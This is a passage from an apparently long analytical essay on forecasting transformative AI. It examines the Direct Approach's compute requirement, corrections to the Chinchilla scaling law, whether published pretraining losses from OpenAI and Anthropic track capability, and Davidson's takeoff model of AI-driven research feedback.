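The worked example shows roughly where the median comes from. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a requirement of 2.1 × 10^31 is nearly 900,000 times larger. At the 10.5-fold yearly growth in the earlier illustration, training runs would reach it in 5.8 years, in late 2028. This date is close to the published median partly by luck, because that median comes from sampling wide ranges and uses the lowered requirement.

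Epoch AI cautions that the model's output does not represent its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive. The estimate has also changed over time. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis quoted a median of 2033 from the interactive model, with a 79% chance of arrival by 2100.

Convergence Analysis also tested how the median of 2033 changes with different inputs. It moved to 2057 if the AI must fool its judge for ten papers' worth of text instead of one, and to 2076 if human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one. A better judge moves the median later because the model has to imitate people more closely.

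### The correction to the scaling law

Both of the Direct Approach's inventors later helped to show that some details of the scaling law behind it were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues did not have DeepMind's data for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), so they recovered 245 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outlying runs that had very little data for their model size and refitted the formula to the other 240.

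The original constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. DeepMind's paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 10^11 tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the resulting values were so small that they met the program's stopping condition. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the original paper reported such narrow error ranges, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

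The table applies each set of constants to the worked example.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
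| FLOP to match a 5,600-token paper | 2.1 × 10^31 | 1.2 × 10^31 | 1.7 × 10^29 |
| Extra compute for tenfold longer text | 10^6.5 | 10^6.5 | 10^5.6 |

The correction lowers the requirement about 120-fold. It also lowers the amount of training text from 42 quadrillion tokens to about 600 trillion.

Convergence Analysis found a shift of similar size when it put the corrected constants into a copy of Epoch AI's code. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. This code used different assumptions from the interactive model, so only the direction and rough size of the shift carry over to the 2029 forecast. At 10.5-fold growth a year, a 120-fold lower requirement would bring the date forward by only about two years. The ten-year shift suggests that limits on spending and algorithmic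 progress had already slowed growth by the 2040s in that version.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked DeepMind's results and found that the best ratio of data to model size holds up. This supports using the ratio to plan training runs, but it is weaker support for the Direct Approach, which depends on how fast the loss approaches its floor. Two fits can agree closely on the best ratio and still differ a hundredfold in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

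### Extrapolating to an unknown floor

The floor, E, is a problem even with the corrected constants. Its two estimates, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than seven times the divergence of 0.0166 that the worked example has to reach. Even the standard error of the corrected estimate, 0.03, is larger than that divergence.

These errors affect the calculation through the exponents, not directly, because Barnett and Besiroglu don't subtract E from a measured loss. One procedure fits all five constants together, so a slightly higher E comes with a reducible loss that falls faster.

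*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those the standard fitting method returned. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further. The worked example's result is about 7 billion times the 3 × 10^21 FLOP at which Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments stopped.

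The estimated floor also depends on the dataset and the training method. Hoffmann and colleagues describe it as the entropy of natural text, but the fit only finds the level at which their type of model seems to stop improving. A model that sees a limited stretch of preceding text, for example, can't use clues from further back. E would then include some real divergence, which the calculation would miss. The estimated compute requirement would be too low, even though it is meant to be an upper bound.

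The dependence on the dataset also makes the method hard to apply to newer loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measured loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and outsiders don't know the loss floor for that code, so they can't convert the figures into k-performance.

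### Web text and scientific text

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models mostly on web pages and books, while the target is a scientific paper. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of text matters by training 528 models on six datasets, some entirely code and others with none. Each dataset had its own loss floor, and the loss fell at different rates, with exponents on one dataset between 0.88 and 1.13 times those on another. Applied to the original constants, that range would change the factor by which compute must grow for tenfold longer text from 10^6.5 to between 10^5.8 and 10^7.4.

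They also tested each model on text from datasets it had not trained on, which is more relevant to the Direct Approach. Loss on this text levelled off well above its floor. For instance, models trained on web text with little or no code improved less and less on code as their loss on web text fell. If the same is true of scientific papers, a model trained only on web text would never reach a divergence of 0.0166 on papers, however much compute its developer used.

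In practice, developers include scientific papers in the training data, which removes the worst of this problem. But papers are a small part of the mixture, so a developer could lower the average loss by adding more of some other kind of text, with little effect on the model's ability to do science.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on a second web dataset and on code from GitHub, and found similar results for how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues agree that this division barely depends on the dataset. But they found that the level of the loss and how fast it falls vary between datasets, and the forecast depends on both.

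### Papers and research

Before writing a paper, researchers choose a question, design an experiment and collect data. A model might copy the way people write up results without being able to do any of this. The defence is that if a model's papers contain sound arguments and results that hold up, it must have some reliable way of producing them.

How far this defence works depends on the judge. Barnett and Besiroglu allow a judge of any strength, with tools and unlimited time, but a slowdown factor of 53 describes a reader who misses 98% of the evidence. At the target divergence in the worked example, an ideal judge would identify the model after 106 tokens, or about 80 words. The model's text passes as human for a whole paper only because the reader misses so much, and the missed evidence might include the errors that make the science wrong. A judge who could rerun the analysis would find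 those errors and so have a lower slowdown factor. A factor of 10 already raises the requirement to about 10^36 FLOP.

Sempere also questions whether the assumption that language is ergodic holds for new discoveries. The assumption implies that a long enough sample contains every important pattern, but no training set contains papers not yet written. He is unsure how much this matters and accepts the assumption as a reasonable approximation.

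He also points out that the formula is inaccurate for a model that is nearly perfect but makes rare, obvious mistakes, as image generators did with human hands. One such mistake can take the judge from even odds to near certainty, far past the threshold. The judge therefore reads more text on average than the formula predicts for the same divergence, so the formula overstates the compute needed. But people notice obvious mistakes easily, so their slowdown factor would be lower for such a model, which raises the compute requirement again.

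In their 2023 report, Barnett and Besiroglu propose testing the method on games before relying on it for science, but they do not run the tests. A forecaster would predict the compute needed to reach human level at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then compare the predictions with what developers used. The length of a game also suggests a natural value for k.

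## Does a lower pretraining loss mean a more capable model?

The Direct Approach infers a model's ability from its prediction error. Until late 2026, outsiders could compare loss with ability only in openly published models, because the leading companies did not publish their models' losses. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

People who treat loss as a proxy for capability may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a model with lower loss is usually better at most tasks. A stronger claim is that loss predicts specific abilities, so a developer could tell from a model's loss whether it can, say, find a subtle bug. The strongest is that models become transformative at a known level of loss. Forecasting a date from a loss curve requires the strongest claim, because the forecaster has to know which level the curve must reach.

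### OpenAI's losses and the argument from compression

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a chart of the losses of 13 base models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. A base model has been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, held out of the training data. The chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for loss.

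GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026). OpenAI wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). Raising e to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely options for the next token that would have the same average uncertainty. That number is 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

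Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a pretraining loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is equivalent to choosing between about two options. He chose this range by extrapolating from what models did at earlier loss levels, and the figure of two options has no special significance.

Pachocki's argument for watching loss is about compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because a program can store a token in −log₂(q) bits if the model gave that token probability q. A loss of 0.99 is 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 is 1.10. To predict text that well, a model has to pick up the patterns that produced it. The next line of a program depends on what the program is for, and the next step of a proof depends on the steps before it. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that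 this training creates. In chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, a model writes out its working before it answers. This does not lower the loss.

He also wants companies to use loss and other measurements to slow themselves down. Each would commit not to cross an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to a set standard. He wrote that publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors, but he considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

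Even if compression does drive intelligence, the argument doesn't establish how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities. Loss is an average over all tokens, and in code many tokens are easy to guess, such as closing brackets and names that have already appeared. The few tokens that decide whether a program works have little effect on the average. On long tasks, small improvements in accuracy per step can also greatly raise the chance of success. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 98% per step increases that to about 36%.

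### The break in early 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors, now works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. There Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. They left one point, an internal OpenAI model, out of the fit. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend put the recent fall at four to ten times the earlier rate.

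The earlier slope is an average of two different periods. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2.

Pachocki's window depends heavily on which slope continues. From 0.76, a developer moving at the recent rate would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, reaching those values would take 2.7 to 3.6 years.

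Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the break is a measurement artefact, Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. He also notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens to guess, each of them harder, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. The change might therefore hide some progress around 2024, but it could not by itself produce a sudden fall two years later.

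The choice of test text could also matter, because recent models train on more code and might have improved on code without improving much elsewhere. Ivanov checked this on open models by measuring their losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three measures agreed closely, and switching between them barely changed the results. The choice of text is therefore less likely to explain the whole break, although nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on its models.

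A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a base model code-named Spud in similar terms, and Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break. The company also had more chips than its earlier runs had used. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large run of three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but does not insist on it. If it is right, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent slope. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and 2026, when the loss reached 0.76, it fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, less than a third of the recent rate.

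AI may also have started to speed up pretraining research. AI agents now write code and run experiments at the leading companies, partly to improve training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

If the loss fell because OpenAI had a backlog of delayed improvements, the fall should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has used them up. If it fell because AI helped the researchers, that help should continue, and other companies whose researchers use similar agents should benefit too.

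### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data offer a partial test of these explanations. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), the curve that Jared Kaplan published runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits the catching-up explanation well, since Anthropic had less to catch up on. Anthropic's smaller acceleration could still come from AI-aided research or from larger training runs, and the two companies' loss curves are not enough to tell which.

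Kaplan partly agrees with Pachocki's case for loss, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gives three objections to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica reports a related worry that companies would use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways to train.

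In principle, a model's loss can easily change without a matching change in capability. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some tokens zero probability, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Less extreme distortions can happen by accident. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which compared several open base models on private code, found faults in some of the software that runs them. Models can also learn the quirks of the program that extracted their training text, so Magic prepared its test text with a different program.

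### Reinforcement learning and the case of o3

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and adjusts it towards whatever worked. This happens after pretraining, so the base model's loss doesn't reflect the resulting gains in capability. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how large the gains missing from the loss can be. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these models' losses next to their scores on AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

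| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and came third on capability, 12 points behind o3. Three of Anthropic's models give a milder example. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

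Ranking models by pretraining loss therefore fails when they differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had. It works better for models with similar training after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and beat it by 10 points.

Changes in the pace of loss and capability improvements match no better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat then. When it began to fall steeply in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index showed a matching change in trend.

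Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in base loss. A model that reasons at length, checks its work and tries again can do better on a benchmark even if it is hardly better at predicting the next token. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so they reward this skill. OpenAI's models have relied on the two sources of progress in different proportions over time. Better use of tokens could have raised scores while loss stayed flat, and lower loss could have raised them later, so that the index rose steadily throughout. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its reports.

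The WeirdML benchmark, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, offers some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that an index built from WeirdML results shows no acceleration in 2024. This is what one would expect if the gains of that period came largely from longer reasoning and repeated attempts. Epoch AI suggests a slightly different reason, that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

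The timing of reinforcement learning at each company may also matter. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same jump from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, the big changes in both companies' pace came from a stage of training that their loss curves don't cover.

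### How well loss predicts ability in other models

Anyone can measure the loss of open models. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how well language models compress text with how well they do on benchmarks, and found that average scores rise almost linearly with compression. This is good evidence that models with lower loss are more capable overall, but weaker evidence about specific abilities, because an average over many benchmarks can rise smoothly while individual skills appear at different times.

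Du (2024) tested individual tasks and found that loss predicted performance on 12 datasets, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, although they were already improving on others. This threshold was the same for all such tasks.

A shared threshold gives Pachocki's window some support, because it shows that particular levels of loss can matter. But Du found the threshold by looking at models on both sides of it, while Pachocki's window lies beyond any loss for which OpenAI has described the accompanying abilities. In a post about OpenAI's chart that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. If nobody did so for the levels that models have already passed, a forecast of what happens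 at 0.70 deserves little confidence.

Ivanov's work from November 2026 is the most direct test of loss on recent models. It covers 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the base model's tokenizer-adjusted loss and the finished model's release date. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

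In that formula, scores at a fixed loss rose 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The release date stands for everything that improved outside pretraining, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if results from open models carry over to closed ones.

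The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was about three times as large as a year of gains at fixed pretraining loss in Ivanov's data. The comparison is rough because the scores come from two different indices. A larger gain from GPT-4o to o3 makes sense, though, because every model in Ivanov's set already reasons before it answers, so his estimate leaves out the one-off gain from introducing reasoning.

These gains also undermine the idea of a fixed loss threshold for transformative ability, because the loss at which a given ability appears rises as reinforcement learning improves. If a model with a loss of 0.76 today can do what required a loss of 0.73 a year earlier, any such threshold needs a date, just as a compute requirement needs a reference year.

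Changes in training data also make losses hard to compare, because a model does better on text that resembles what it trained on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipes with each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed test text, although the scores were noisier. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The losses in OpenAI's chart are also hard to compare, since the company presumably changed its training data many times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

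### Why the curves do not give a compute requirement

A forecaster can't skip the extrapolation from small models by reading the distance to human-like text from OpenAI's chart of a dozen losses. The chart shows total loss, while the Direct Approach needs the reducible part. Calculating that part requires subtracting the lowest achievable loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for its code.

Two made-up floors show how much this matters. Both are below 0.68, because otherwise Pachocki's window could not be reached. The table uses the corrected scaling-law constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a slowdown factor of 53 and a judge who requires 90% confidence.

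| | Floor of 0.40 | Floor of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Reducible loss of a model at 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Growth in effective compute between them | 7× | 120× |
| Text a human judge needs to identify the model at 0.76 | 260 tokens | 850 tokens |
| Further effective compute to pass for 5,600 tokens | 30 million× | 40,000× |
| Time this takes at 10.5-fold growth a year | 7.3 years | 4.5 years |

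The two published losses are compatible with very different amounts of progress and with arrival dates almost three years apart. More data points would help somewhat, because the loss curve should bend as it approaches its floor. But OpenAI plotted loss against date rather than training FLOP, so nobody outside the company can fit a scaling law to the points. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

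Differences between tokenizers add a smaller error. The formula measures the judge's reading in tokens, so the result is off when the divergence per token comes from one tokenizer and the paper's length is counted with another. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem, and Ivanov's adjustment does something similar.

The text also differs from the Direct Approach's target, a scientific paper. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores open models on how well they predict many kinds of text, with lower scores being better. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 3.1 on C++ code, 6.5 on physics papers and 9.1 on fan fiction. Code is about half as hard to predict as physics papers on this measure, and loss on code could fall by more or less than loss on papers.

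Reinforcement learning breaks the link between pretraining loss and capability more fundamentally. The curves show the loss of the base model, but the judge in the Direct Approach would read the output of the finished model. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't necessarily keep a model's style close to human writing, and it may move the text further away while making the model more useful. A judge might then identify o3 as a machine sooner than GPT-4o, even though o3 is far more capable. Barnett and Besiroglu never treated indistinguishability as necessary for competence, so this doesn't refute them, but every capability gain that loss doesn't capture makes their upper bound on compute looser.

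## The compute gap between partial and full automation

A compute requirement for human-level AI marks only the point of full automation. Long before AI can do all cognitive work, it will do some of it, including part of the research that improves AI, and this will bring full automation sooner. In January 2023 Tom Davidson published a draft report for Open Philanthropy that models this feedback. He kept Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement almost unchanged, but made the growth rates depend on how much research people and AI do. He also added a lower threshold, at which AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson calls the time between that threshold and full automation "takeoff", and his Full Takeoff Model estimates how long it lasts.

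### What counts as automating 20% of tasks

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or does with the brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out why a pipe leaks and how to fix it, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by the total wages people earned doing it in 2020, as he explains in the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*.

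AI can "readily" perform a task if firms would profit from the engineering and reorganisation needed to hand the task to AI, and could finish both within a year if they made them a priority. To automate the task, developers must also be able to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it. Davidson values the 20% threshold at about $10 trillion a year, because world output is around $100 trillion and about half of it goes to labour.

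The definition covers what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it, so economic statistics don't show the percentage. Davidson thought the AI of early 2023 could automate less than 1% of tasks. Automating 1% would add about $0.5 trillion a year to output, while analysts then valued the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion. But sales lag behind capability when firms are slow to reorganise, so two forecasters could defend quite different percentages for the same system.

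### From compute to the share of tasks

Davidson's best guess is that full automation would take a training run of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, and that 20% automation would take 10^32. The ratio, 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap. The model interpolates for the levels in between, so that 50% automation takes about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. It also extends the curve downwards, with no automation below 10^30 FLOP and 5% of tasks automated at about 4 × 10^30.

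The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can automate. It then calculates how much research people and AI do together, and how much this improves software and chips before the next step. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three production functions, for software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy's output. Each takes labour, machines and AI as inputs.

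### Crossing the gap with human effort alone

If AI did none of the research and effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take log(10,000) / log(2.5), or 10 years. At 12-fold growth a year, it would take 3.7 years.

The slower rate is close to what Davidson expected. In his model, investors "wake up" to AI once it can automate about 6% of tasks. Spending then grows about 25% a year on software research and about 17% a year on hardware research, while world spending on AI chips doubles every three years. The share of the world's chips used by the largest training run also triples each year until it reaches a cap. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold once the share stops rising. With these figures, Davidson estimates that crossing the gap would take about eight years.

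### The equations for automation and research

Economists already had a way to describe machines taking over tasks. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, the output of task i is

Y_i = ψ_K × K_i + ψ_L × L_i

where K_i is the capital devoted to the task, L_i is the labour, and the two ψ terms are their productivities. Either input can do the whole task alone. Davidson uses the same kind of model, with AI taking the place of machines in cognitive tasks. Total output combines all the tasks:

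Y = (average of Y_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how well more output on one task can make up for less on another. At ρ = 1, the substitution is complete. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest task limits total output. Davidson uses −0.5, based on what he calls weakly relevant evidence.

If AI automates half of all tasks, people move to the other half and do twice as much of each. This doubles total output as long as AI also doubles output on its half. Developers can run far more AIs than there were workers, so output on the automated half keeps growing. With ρ = −0.5, even unlimited AI output on that half raises the total by only another factor of four, because the human half limits it. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − x) and at most 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ), which is 1 / (1 − x)^3 when ρ = −0.5. Output grows by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95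 when 20% of tasks are automated, 2 to 8 for half, and 4 to 64 for three-quarters.

The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of output. The model then needs to know how much progress the research buys. For software,

S = S₀ × (R / R₀)^r

where S is software efficiency, R is all the research done up to that point, and S₀ and R₀ are their starting values. The exponent r is the returns parameter. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. From historical data Davidson estimates r at about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware.

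Returns diminish even when r is above 1. With r = 1.25, doubling software efficiency takes 74% more cumulative research. The next doubling takes 74% more than the new total, so each doubling needs about 1.74 times as much new research as the last. A research team of constant size would therefore make slower and slower progress, and progress stays steady only if research effort keeps growing, which is why economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model.

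If AI does all the software research, the research effort keeps growing, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, but the next doubling needs only 1.74 times the work, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Davidson expects the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. If nothing else got in the way, all later doublings would fit into the following seven months. If r were below 1, each doubling would need more than twice the work of the last, so progress would slow down instead. Software efficiency must also reach a ceiling eventually, and researchers need chips to run experiments. Davidson puts the chance of a temporary runaway in software, with hardware roughly fixed, at about 65%.

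### What feedback adds

A simplified calculation shows how much feedback shortens takeoff. Suppose every further task takes the same amount of progress to automate, and progress speeds up in proportion to 1 / (1 − x), the lower limit in the formula above. When AI has automated 20% of tasks, each step takes 80% as long as it would without AI's help, and this share falls steadily to zero as AI approaches full automation. The average is 40%, so the 10-year crossing shrinks to 4 years and the 3.7-year crossing to 1.5.

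Davidson's simulations also give a factor of about 2.5. The table shows how his estimate of takeoff changed as he added detail.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate, human effort only | 8 |
| Full model, human effort only | 12 |
| Full model with AI feedback | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The last step, from five years to three, has two causes. Davidson drew the inputs at random and redrew any set which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap, and the median gap fell from 10,000 to about 2,000, which shortened takeoff to about four years. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. AI may then already do much of that research when takeoff starts, and the stronger feedback shortens takeoff by about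 another year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that by the start of takeoff AI will have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research and sped up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median simulation, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away.

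### The original dates

The simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, with a 10% chance by 2030 and at least a 10% chance of a date after 2100. Cotra's method gave a median of 2053 with the same distribution of compute requirements. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from early AI and about two to faster growth in spending. The published figures vary a little between versions of the model. The interactive model put full automation at about 2040 on his best-guess settings, while its online description gives a median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years.

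The compute requirement still has a large effect. When Davidson lowered its median from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, close to the worked example for the Direct Approach, the date moved to 2034 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. His personal estimate of takeoff was also three years, but with a wider range than the simulations, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th. He widened the range because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to work.

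### The 2025 update

In early 2025 another forecaster reran the model with newer figures. Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. For software, the update kept r at 1.25 and assumed research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, to match the measured yearly gain in algorithms of about 3-fold (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Faster growth alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

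Lowering the compute requirement had a bigger effect. The forecaster judged that the best models of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's curve has about six orders of magnitude between the first 1% of tasks and the last, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. At 12-fold annual growth, going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP takes 4.9 years, which ends in late 2029. Feedback accounts for the one-year difference from the late 2028 date.

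The update's headline mean of about 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035. The forecaster worked these out on spreadsheets with preset growth rates, which slow down in two of the three, and left out most of the feedback until the final year. The mean therefore summarizes three hand-built cases and gives little information about probability. The fastest scenario had AI doing all cognitive tasks by the end of 2026, which is now close, and AI cannot yet do them all.

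The 2.5% is a judgement, supported by a benchmark of research-engineering tasks and interviews with AI researchers. The forecaster thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. On Davidson's curve, that tenfold range changes the requirement by a factor of about 11, which growth of 12-fold a year would cover in only about a year. The size of the gap matters more, because two extra orders of magnitude between the AI of 2024 and full automation would add almost two years, before accounting for any feedback.

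### How Davidson estimated the gap

Nobody has seen AI cross the gap, so Davidson estimated its size from several kinds of indirect evidence. The table gives the gap each kind suggests, in orders of magnitude, and the weight he gave it on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of the time | Tightens the upper limit | 3 |
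| Differences in compute needed between fields | About 5 | 4 |
| Improvement with compute within one field | About 5 | 3 |
| Tasks that need training over long stretches of work | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller | 4 |

The case for a wide gap is that some tasks are much easier for AI than others. Extrapolated test scores suggested that language models would master the easiest benchmarks with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson reduced this to three orders of magnitude because scaling had become more efficient, then added two because work in the economy varies more than test questions. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, also took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language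 model of similar size. Davidson also compares this to farming. Machines and better methods have probably taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, without coming close to doing everything a person can.

Evidence from human brain size suggests a narrower gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such increases, which would add about 110 points. Davidson thinks that would be enough to go from doing under 20% of tasks to doing nearly all of them. If training compute rises with the square of model size, a model ten times larger needs 100 times the compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. The calculation extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although a machine's abilities can be uneven, as with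 a pocket calculator that outperforms people only at arithmetic.

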